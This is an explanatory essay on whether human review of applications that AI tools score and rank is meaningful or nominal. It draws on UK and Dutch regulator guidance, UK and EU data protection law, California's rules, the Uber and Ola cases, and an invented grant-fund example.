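# Human Review of Applications Ranked by AI: What Makes It Meaningful

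## How applications are scored, ranked and passed to a reviewer

Employers, public agencies, universities, lenders and funders often receive more applications than their staff can read carefully, and many now use prioritisation tools, which are software that scores, ranks or sorts applications before a person decides on them. Here, "application" means any request for a job, a benefit, a visa, a grant, a loan or a place on a course. The person who decides, the reviewer, sees the tool's output and confirms or changes the outcome before it takes effect.

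Organisations combine AI ranking with human review to get speed from the software and judgement from the person. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewer exercised that judgement, because an approval after an hour's reading and one after a glance may leave the same entry in the log. The stages before the review also limit what even a careful reviewer can correct.

### The path of one application

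A job candidate might answer written questions on a website and sit a skills test. An AI tool analyses both and assigns a suitability or "fit" score, a common output of recruitment software. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recruiters set weights for features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the algorithm scores each candidate accordingly. No person has assessed the candidate at this point, since the recruiter's only judgement so far is about what the job requires.

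Other tools learn from past cases. According to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of the UK benefits system, has used one since around 2022. It scores requests for an advance on the first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the tool as a supervised binary classifier. Developers give this type of model the characteristics and outcomes of past requests, and the software finds the pattern that best separates one class (here, fraudulent requests) from the other. When a new request arrives, the model processes the claim data in real time and returns a probability of fraud.

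A model trained on past outcomes can learn only from what earlier staff noticed and recorded. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the record for a tool that flags messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm, gives an example. The staff whose flags became the training data had flagged only messages with particular key words. Some urgent messages without those words may therefore have entered the data as non-urgent, and the model would have learned to pass over similar messages.

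A score has no effect until the organisation uses it to rank or divide the applications. A rank depends on who else applied, so the same application can come 150th in a year with few applicants and 300th in a year with many. Some tools instead divide the scale into colour bands. These are quick to read, but they can separate two candidates who are one point apart and make candidates at opposite ends of the amber band look alike. The cut-off is the score or rank below which nobody reads an application in full. It may be set where applications stop being good enough, or only where staff run out of time to read them, and an applicant just below it cannot tell which.

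Systems differ in what they show the reviewer. In one case that ICO describes, the recruiting manager can open each candidate's overall colour (red, amber or green) and a copy of the candidate's responses. The colour is the tool's recommendation, a term that covers anything the tool shows the reviewer about one application, whether a score, a rank, a band or a proposed outcome. At DWP, by contrast, the employee who checks a request for an advance receives no risk rating and does not know that the model sent it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral is weaker evidence that the request is risky. This removes the most obvious occasion for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

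Finally, the reviewer decides. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. The applicant learns the outcome, which may also be used to retrain the tool. DWP, for example, uses the flags that its staff add to messages for retraining. If reviewers merely agreed with the tool, retraining on their decisions will teach it to repeat its own recommendations. One way to avoid this is to use a control group. DWP staff also judge a random sample of advance requests, which DWP compares with the model's selections. In 2024–25, the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

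### Four uses of a tool

Prioritisation tools are used for quite different purposes, and the harm from a mistake depends at least as much on the purpose as on the accuracy of the score.

The mildest use of a score is to set the order in which staff read. Universal Credit claimants send their case managers around 2 million messages a month through an online journal. (These are not applications, but the mechanism is the same.) The DWP tool searches each message for certain words and phrases, weights each one, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. Messages above a chosen threshold appear in red on the case manager's dashboard. In 2024, 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision), and it flagged 79.7% of all urgent messages (its recall). DWP expected the low precision because urgent messages are rare. A false flag takes up a little of a case manager's time.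 Missed urgent messages are more worrying, but staff still answer every message, so a miss only delays the reply. That delay can be serious when someone is at risk of harm, though the manual flagging that the tool replaced took over 24 hours.

When applications are sorted into light and heavy scrutiny, the score also changes what the organisation asks of the applicant. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, describes local councils that use risk scores to decide how much evidence a benefit applicant must supply. Officials may ask applicants with low scores only for copies of documents, while those with higher scores must provide originals and may also get phone calls and home visits. The advances model also sorts requests this way. Those with a high risk score wait for an employee, and the median delay for those the employee then approves is one day longer than for requests approved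 automatically. Even one extra day can matter to these applicants, who asked for money because they cannot wait for the first payment.

DWP is now testing another model of this type. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the model helps to select Universal Credit claims for review, that the department says staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers have warned of disadvantages for some claimants. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether someone receives the correct amount, and that an error may be an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% DWP had expected. There is an obvious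 case for choosing claims better, since four in five reviews were of people whose claims were right.

The parliamentary record is narrower than the press report. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (race, sex, disability and so on). Lilian Greenwood answered on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Her answer rules out only direct referrals, so it is compatible with the test. A Targeted Case Review checks accuracy, and suspicion of fraud would arise only from what it found, but the claimant has to go through the review either way.

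Applicants have the most at stake when a tool is used to screen them out. An employer that looks properly only at green candidates, or a fund that reads only the top of its list, rejects everyone else without a proper review. Under DWP's advances model, by contrast, staff read the requests that look suspicious and the unread ones get paid. Employers and DWP can both truthfully say that a person looks at the cases the tool picks out, but in hiring the people who most need a second look are the least likely to get it.

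A language model can also summarise the file without scoring it or applying a cut-off. It condenses the form, the references and the correspondence into a page, and the reviewer works from that page. A good summary is convenient, but a summary can also leave out something important. If it omits the sentence in which an applicant explains a two-year gap in employment, the reviewer sees the gap and has no reason to suspect that an explanation exists. A reviewer can disagree with a score, but has to open the original file to find an omission.

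Many processes combine these uses, and this may be unintentional. A list that managers meant only as a reading order becomes a screen if staff run out of time before reaching the bottom.

### Decision support, automated decisions and the loop

Decision-support software informs a person who then decides, whereas in automated decision-making (ADM) the software's output takes effect as the decision. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, explains that some automatic outcomes are not decisions by the system. A business that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the till applies the rule. But when a lettings platform's system analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person. By the same reasoning,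 an online form that rejects applicants for a driving job who have no licence applies the employer's own rule, whereas a fit score evaluates the candidate.

Where there is an evaluation, the part a person plays afterwards determines whether the decision is solely automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement. In one example from the guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. A human resources manager reviews the data and then issues a warning, so the decision is the manager's. In another example, a bank's profiling system sets credit limits in real time, and no one looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges it, so the decision is solely automated.

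Whether a process is decision support or solely automated decision-making depends partly on how the manager uses the software. A manager may read one candidate's file and use the dashboard to support the decision, but if they don't read the next candidate's file, the dashboard in effect makes that decision. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with thought they were using decision support, while the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions.

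Engineers and weapons-policy specialists distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens to an application until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, outcomes take effect by default while a person supervises, perhaps through alerts, samples or complaints, and steps in when something looks wrong. The second arrangement is much cheaper and suits a spam filter well. It is riskier for applications because the supervisor must first notice a problem, and wrongly refused applicants look the same in the statistics as rightly refused ones.

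The ICO guidance does not use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", but its rules on timing separate the two arrangements fairly clearly. A human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If a human is only on the loop, the decisions they don't check are therefore solely automated. The law does not forbid such decisions outright, but it attaches restrictions and safeguards to those with legal or similarly significant effects. The regulator's examples include the refusal of a benefit or an online credit application.

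One system can contain both arrangements. DWP states that with advances "there is always a human intervention and decision", and a human is in the loop for requests that the model marks as high risk. But the same record also mentions requests that the department approves automatically, so the statement seems to apply only to the flagged requests. Few claimants will object to automatic approval, but the example shows why it is worth asking which applications any such assurance covers.

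### A fund with 1,000 applications

In an invented example, a fund receives 1,000 grant applications, 100 of which deserve funding, meaning that a full and competent reading would accept them. The staff have time to read 200 in full, so they set the cut-off at rank 200. The tool's top 200 includes 80 of the deserving applications. The other 20 are among the 800 below the cut-off, and these are the wrongly low-ranked applications.

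The tool also proposes an outcome for the 200 applications above the cut-off. It recommends funding the first 100, of which 70 are deserving, and refusing the next 100, of which 10 are deserving.

| Rank | Applications | Deserving | Not deserving | Recommendation | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | Fund | 30 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 10 | 90 | Refuse | 10 |
| 201–1,000 | 800 | 20 | 780 | None; not read in full | – |

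Of the 200 recommendations, 40 are wrong. Of these, 30 would fund undeserving projects and 10 would reject deserving ones. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would be right 160 times out of 200, and would fund 70 deserving projects and 30 undeserving ones. A reviewer who made no mistakes would override the 40 wrong recommendations, an override rate of 20%.

These numbers are made up, but a tool that achieved them would not be a bad one. A random selection of 200 applications would include about 20 deserving ones on average, and the tool finds four times as many. DWP reports a factor of around three for its advances model, on a different task and a different measure. The fund's tool also has a recall of 80%, almost the same as the tool that flags urgent messages. The fifth of urgent messages which that tool misses wait longer for a reply, while the fifth of deserving applications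 missed at the fund are refused without anyone reading them.

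## The difference between nominal and substantive review

The fund in the example can truthfully tell its applicants that a person decided each of the 200 cases above the cut-off, but how much this is worth to them depends on what the person did. A review is nominal if a person formally approves the outcome but does not assess the application or could not change the outcome. It is substantive if a person assesses the application, has the power to change the outcome, and would do so if the evidence called for it.

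Review is nominal when the reviewer has full authority but doesn't look at the file, and also when the reviewer looks closely but has no authority to change the decision. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, on which many university places depended. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual used the algorithm. The advisers were not reviewing individual students, but even a careful review of each student would change no grades if the reviewer had no power to alter them.

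A harder case is a reviewer who may spend an hour reading the whole file and has the authority to depart from the recommendation, but would follow it whatever the file contained. The review is still nominal because the reviewer has not assessed the application, which would require forming a view that could differ from the recommendation.

A reviewer can consider a whole application in good faith and still make the wrong decision, so a substantive review is not necessarily a good one. The EDPS sets a higher standard, calling oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. Examining one file can show whether a reviewer assessed that application, but showing that reviewers improve decisions requires examining a large number of them.

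Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) introduced the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people do little more than rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automated system. One of Wagner's cases, which concerns content moderation rather than applications, is a large social network where badly paid workers had a few seconds for each post that software had flagged. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes Wagner's suspicion that the company employed these people partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. EDPS uses the term more loosely, for human decisions that a system's recommendations influence. That seems too broad, because a reviewer who gives a good recommendation some weight and still checks the file is doing what the organisation should want.

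### The argument from the last step

Organisations often defend a ranking process with a short argument:

1. Important decisions about people need human judgement.
2. In this process, a person takes the last step.
3. Therefore human judgement went into the decision.

After reading the research, LOTI, a body that works with London councils on technology, came to doubt that an officer's presence gives councils the efficiency of AI without the harm. Its *Humans in the Loop* explains that, in theory, the officer stops a system from counting as fully automated and also protects against the AI's errors.

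Premise 2 gives only a person's place in a sequence, so it doesn't establish the conclusion about what the person did there. The argument needs a further premise, that whoever takes the last step exercises judgement. That premise is false. For example, a finance director who releases the monthly payroll takes the last step in paying 3,000 people without judging any of their salaries. Nobody objects, because the salaries were properly settled in earlier steps. With a prioritisation tool, the earlier step is the tool's recommendation, and the dispute is over whether anyone judged that recommendation.

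An example in the Dutch draft shows that the last step can fail even when the person notices a mistake. A manager receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming, and sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong employee. But nobody has ever told the manager how to make a change in the system, so the error stands even if the manager formally has the authority to correct it.

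Human judgement can also come earlier in the process. For example, a panel could interview every candidate and write its assessments before software adds up the marks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers a reviewer who checks a finished output to be in a weak position, because the algorithm has more or less made the decision by then. It accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

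### What the reviewer would have done

A better test is whether the reviewer would have changed the outcome if the file had called for it. For example, the tool recommends refusing the application at rank 150 in the fund's list, and the reviewer agrees. If the same reviewer, on the same afternoon, with the same screen and the same pile of files waiting, would also have refused a version of this application that deserved funding, then the contents of the file made no difference and the review was nominal.

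The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. At the fund, an applicant might request £400,000 by mistake when the itemised costs two pages later add up to £40,000. The tool ranks the application low because the amount is over the limit. A reviewer who reads only the score and the headline figure will miss the error, which is clear from the itemised costs.

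A reviewer can pass this test for some errors and fail it for others, for instance by catching typing mistakes but never a misjudged research plan. The standard should therefore be what a full and competent reading would find. Review is then a matter of degree, which depends on the kinds of error the reviewer would catch.

The reviewer must also leave sound recommendations alone. A perfect reviewer at the fund would override the 40 wrong recommendations and no others. A reviewer who overrode one in five at random would have the same override rate, but on average would correct only 8 of the 40 wrong recommendations and overturn 32 of the 160 right ones. That would leave 136 correct decisions, compared with 160 if the reviewer had accepted every recommendation.

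One objection to the test is that if the tool is good, careful and careless reviewers will make similar decisions, because both will nearly always agree with it. Suppose the tool is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. A perfect reviewer who handles 20 files a day then has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of finding nothing to override on a given day. On those days, the reviewer's log would match that of someone who approved everything unread. Over 200 files the chance falls to about 2%, but few managers look at a log that long, and a real reviewer also misses some errors.

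The objection is right about the log, but it doesn't show that the two reviewers are alike. An organisation can test for a difference by giving reviewers files whose right answer it already knows. It can also ask what a reviewer opened and wrote down before seeing the score. The objection does show that agreement alone isn't enough to infer nominal review. EDPS comes close to making that inference when it discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending (a policing case, not an application). It treats officers' frequent agreement with the tool as a classic case of automation bias, but careful officers with an accurate tool would also agree with it often.

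Nobody can repeat an applicant's original review to see whether better evidence would have changed the reviewer's decision. If applicants must prove that the reviewer would have ignored such evidence, they will almost always lose, so it matters a great deal whether the law places the burden of proof on them or on the organisation.

### Why people want a person to look

The usual argument also assumes its first premise, that important decisions need human judgement, without defending it. People give several reasons for this premise, and not all of them require the same kind of review.

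One reason for human review is that a person can correct errors. For example, software may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the applicant's address is protected for their safety. Whether reviewers reduce errors overall is an empirical question. If they spoil more good recommendations than they correct bad ones, concern about errors is a reason to remove them. The EDPS warns against assuming that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. It quotes Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023), who fear that hybrid systems can produce "the worst of both worlds", where humans slow down the software and the software's inflexibility hinders human judgement.

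Reuben Binns gives a different reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). Binns defends individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier cases. A statistical model cannot do this, however accurate it is. It gives an applicant the score that fits past applicants with the same recorded features, so two people with the same features get the same score even if their unrecorded circumstances differ. The Dutch draft adopts Binns's division of labour, in which algorithms reflect general patterns and people attend to the circumstances of the case.

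People generalise too. A grants officer who distrusts a certain kind of business plan has probably learned to do so from earlier plans, and may be less consistent about it than a model. But the officer can also ask whether the generalisation holds this time, and can call the applicant to find out. Individual attention can make decisions less consistent, since two officers may respond differently to the same unusual fact. It also suits some applications better than others. A benefit has conditions that each claimant either meets or doesn't, whereas a fund with money for 100 projects has to compare them. Even then, a reviewer can understand an application on its own terms before comparing it with the rest.

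People also want someone to answer for the decision. If a refused applicant wants reasons, an official who just approved the score can only repeat it, while one who assessed the file can give reasons and defend them.

This is why spot checks are so contentious. Reading every twentieth file may be a sensible way to find faults in a tool, and it could prevent more errors than glancing hurriedly at every file. But the other nineteen applicants get no individual attention, and no official can give reasons for their outcomes. Data protection regulators are not satisfied with this, though it may be enough for someone who cares only about error rates.

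### "A token gesture"

The difference between nominal and substantive review matters in European law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Being refused a benefit or job will normally be significant enough, so disputes are usually about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (2023) that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

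An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having someone click to approve automated decisions, even though the word "solely", taken literally, would allow it. The European guidelines on the article, as quoted in the Dutch draft, rule out avoiding it "by fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For example, if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the guidelines still treat the decisions as solely automated.

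"Actual influence" is best read as meaning that the reviewer's assessment could have changed the outcome, and would have if the file had warranted it. If the term required the reviewer to have changed the outcome, no one who agreed with a recommendation could count as involved, and organisations would have a reason to make pointless overrides.

Article 22 also provides for human intervention after a decision. When a solely automated decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can still ask for a human to intervene. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its draft advice for intervention before the decision, but notes that it is relevant to both kinds. A review in which someone only clicks a button would be no more meaningful after the decision than before it.

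### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the wording of Article 22, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, until section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. The word "meaningful" has moved from regulators' guidance into the statute, which does not define it. Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

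The same section sets a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves cases without reading them still has that opportunity. Because Parliament worded the two tests differently, meaningful involvement in an ordinary benefit or job application presumably requires more than a chance to intervene.

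The reform also changed the rules for solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must now tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. These limits matter for disability benefits because applications are largely about health.

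An organisation whose reviewers are meaningfully involved does not have to provide those four safeguards under Article 22C. If an organisation's reviewers only sign, and nobody finds out, its applicants are worse off than those of a competitor that admits to automation. But employers now have less reason to keep a token reviewer. Under the old article, an employer that admitted that its software made the decisions might have had to stop. Now it can often carry on if it provides the safeguards.

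The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 is the best guide to what "meaningful" means. It lists five criteria, which the ICO calls non-exhaustive. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented fund.

| ICO's criterion | A reviewer at the fund who fails it |
|---|---|
| Assesses and reviews the decision at a point where this affects the outcome | Reads the file after the refusal has gone out |
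| Is able to influence the outcome | Can leave a comment, which nobody reads |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Must refuse everything the tool marks for refusal |
| Has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Doesn't know that the tool ignores attachments |
| Takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | Sees the score and the rank but not the application |

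The reviewer should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, which is why the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks. Designing the system doesn't count as human review, because it happens before there is an applicant whose outcome the designer could change. Entering an applicant's data doesn't count either if the software then decides. In one of the ICO's examples, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift. People built the system and hired the worker, but nobody reviews or adjusts the pay, so the decision is solely automated.

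Organisations should also keep a record of how the human was involved. A note of what the reviewer read and why they agreed would be better evidence than a bare approval, though people can learn to write such notes by rote. The draft doesn't specify how detailed the record must be.

These criteria are close to the definition of substantive review, but they mostly concern what a reviewer can and should do. It is harder to regulate whether the reviewer would depart from a bad recommendation, and the draft addresses this only by requiring involvement that is active and has "actual impact on the outcome". ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

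The guidance is not yet final. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and in August the law firm Arnold & Porter still expected the final text that summer (*UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO's list of forthcoming guidance, *Technology*, gives the date as winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the ICO's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect until 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account where relevant.

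### The Dutch guidance and California's definition

The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says that human intervention should contribute to the decision and not have "only a symbolic function", and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result. The guidance keeps the draft's four parts. The part on people covers whether reviewers can consider every relevant factor, use their own discretion and understand the algorithm. The part on technology and design includes what the screen shows and in what order. The part on process covers timing, workload and authority, and the part on governance covers training, testing and monitoring. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*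 (2025), the monitoring should include override rates.

The ICO describes what one reviewer should do with one decision, while the Dutch authority asks an organisation many questions about the conditions in which its reviewers work and stresses in its draft that these are not a checklist. The Dutch approach probably comes closer to the causes of nominal review, since a reviewer with too many files and too little time can meet every requirement in a job description and still not read them. It is also harder to enforce, because an organisation can answer dozens of questions reasonably well and it may still be unclear whether it has passed.

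The draft does contain one fairly clear test. Reviewers should have discretion to rely on the algorithm's data alone or to bring in other information. Without it, the decision may still be solely automated. In the draft's example, a warehouse algorithm flags a worker who clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer with access only to the clocking-in data could not have found this out.

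Even a large public body can struggle to show that its review is meaningful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that officials may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination, so that people can then assess the selected cases with meaningful human intervention. In its response, the Dutch tax administration, Belastingdienst, acknowledged the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did, two possibilities that are difficult to tell apart from outside.

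California defines human involvement in binding regulations under its consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing and education, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on such tools. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

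All three conditions have to hold, so a manager with full authority who looks only at a fit score does not count as involved under California's definition. As in the UK, a business that meets the definition falls entirely outside the rules on automated decisions. The definition leaves a small gap, because a reviewer who understands the score, studies the file and has the authority to disagree seems to meet all the conditions even if they defer every time for fear of being wrong. A regulator could argue that such a reviewer hasn't really analysed anything, but would find that hard to prove.

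### Uber and Ola

Courts have rarely had to decide how much review is enough. The best-known cases concern existing drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, not job applicants, but the legal question is the same. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola had subjected drivers to automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in an account on UK Human Rights Blog that, to his knowledge, no court had found this for workers before. The drivers were less successful against Uber. The court accepted the company's claim that its specialists examined suspected fraud before it deactivated an account.

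On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber, holding that the company had not shown that its staff's part in the deactivations was much more than a purely symbolic act. In the parallel case it again found that Ola had made automated decisions, and it ordered the companies to give drivers information about how such decisions worked. The Uber ruling is more useful for anyone who reviews applications, because people had been involved and the court considered how much their involvement mattered. The court also expected Uber to provide the evidence, which is reasonable because an applicant cannot rerun the review and only the organisation knows who opened the file, for how long and with what instructions.

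Since then, the Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

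The size of the fine will get employers' attention, but they can't infer from it how much review they need. The authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so it had no human review to assess, and the courts have yet to rule on the appeal. An employer whose recruiters spend twenty seconds on each candidate can conclude from the case only that this may be safer than no review at all.

Cases closer to hiring may follow. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a software vendor's article of 3 December 2026, reports that European regulators have chosen automated recruitment decisions for their joint enforcement action in 2027.

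### The duty to inquire

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, points out that public bodies' automated decisions must comply with equality and administrative law as well as data protection law. In England, administrative law includes a duty of inquiry from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Tameside*, which requires officials to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

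*AI in local decision making*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to councils that use AI. An authority that cannot explain the source, relevance and reliability of the important inputs may struggle to show that it made the decision properly. The duty seems to apply just as naturally to the reviewer. A housing officer who refuses an application because of its low score, without opening the attached medical letter, has arguably failed to take a reasonable step. Saying that the software had processed the letter would not help much unless the officer had some reason to think it processed such letters well.

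This approach avoids the argument about the word "solely" because a court can ask what the officer did to find out the relevant facts without deciding whether the officer or the software made the decision. It also applies equally to partly automated systems. This is an advantage because many government systems are partly automated, as Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) observe in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*.

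But the duty has limits. Courts generally leave it to officials to decide how much inquiry a case needs, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An official with a well-tested tool and hundreds of claims to get through might persuade a judge that a brief look was enough. Private employers and lenders do not owe the duty. A claimant who wins will often get only a fresh decision, which may be another refusal.

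### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies, disputes the assumption behind all these tests that requiring human review does some good. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency that wants a flawed or controversial tool can make it look legitimate, without improving it, by pointing to the human who will oversee it. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer for not stopping it.

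One defence of the rules, that a weak check is still better than none, is persuasive if the agency would have bought the tool anyway. But Green argues that the promise of oversight is part of what gets the tool approved, in which case a weak check should be compared with not using the tool. The fair comparison depends on the agency. A council that already has too few staff to read its applications may well automate under any rules. A ministry that needs public consent for a fraud model may not get it without promising a human decision.

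Reviewers may also fail because of the conditions in which organisations put them. Most people would miss errors if they had twenty seconds per file and a red warning at the top of the screen. If so, the answer is to improve the conditions, as the Dutch guidance tries to do. Green could accept this and still ask for evidence that reviewers with better conditions, such as enough time, catch the tool's mistakes.

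The law can at least keep responsibility with the organisation. Arnold & Porter stress that the UK rules bind whoever uses the tool's output to make a decision, and that buying the tool from a supplier does not transfer responsibility. The Dutch draft recommends that organisations not punish reviewers for mistakes they make when they go against the algorithm. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the draft also warns against making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. A manager can still blame a junior colleague in private, but these rules and recommendations make that excuse less useful in front of a regulator.

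Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. It is weaker against tests like the ICO's and California's, under which a token reviewer doesn't count. But those tests don't require an organisation to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Green wants agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt a tool, and to submit their case for public approval.

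## Applications the reviewer never opens

Green wants evidence that reviewers correct a tool's mistakes, but reviewers can correct mistakes only in applications they read. At the invented fund, staff read the top 200 in full and might review every one of them substantively. The other 800 applicants are still refused because of their rank. Better training or more time per file would not help them, because reviewers never open their applications.

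The problem arises only when ranking is combined with a cut-off. An official who carefully checks every benefit claim with the help of a score can protect every claimant. But organisations usually rank applications so that they can leave some unread. At the fund, the score alone decides four out of five applications.

### What the ICO found at more than 30 employers

The best evidence that this happens in hiring comes from *Recruitment rewired*, a study the ICO published on 31 March 2026. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told the regulator how they used automation in recruitment. The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. The employers are not a representative sample, since those who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be unusually confident about their practices.

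Most of these employers called their tools decision support because they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened. It concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

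In this study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator considers the red rejections solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped them, even though the manager could have opened every red candidate's answers.

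The case leaves the status of the amber candidates open. Presumably, human involvement was meaningful only for those whose answers the manager weighed. Two amber candidates could then receive the same rejection email but have different legal rights, depending on where the manager stopped reading, and neither would know which rights they had.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter whose tool analyses answers to interview questions and ranks the candidates. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs the tool's recommendations, and can consult other material such as CVs before deciding whether each candidate should progress. This counts as meaningful involvement. The recruiter and the manager could be using the same software, but only the recruiter considers the answers of candidates with poor scores.

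A short look can be a meaningful review if, for example, a candidate has left every answer blank. But an excellent answer would not have helped the red candidates, because the manager would not have read far enough to find it.

The ICO says human involvement must be "applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly", at least within the same stage of hiring. This is hard to reconcile with employers' reason for using these tools, which the ICO itself says is to reduce human labour. An employer that weighs up all 2,000 of its applicants saves much less of it. As an alternative, the ICO allows employers to admit that the rejections of low-scoring applicants are automated and provide the legal safeguards.

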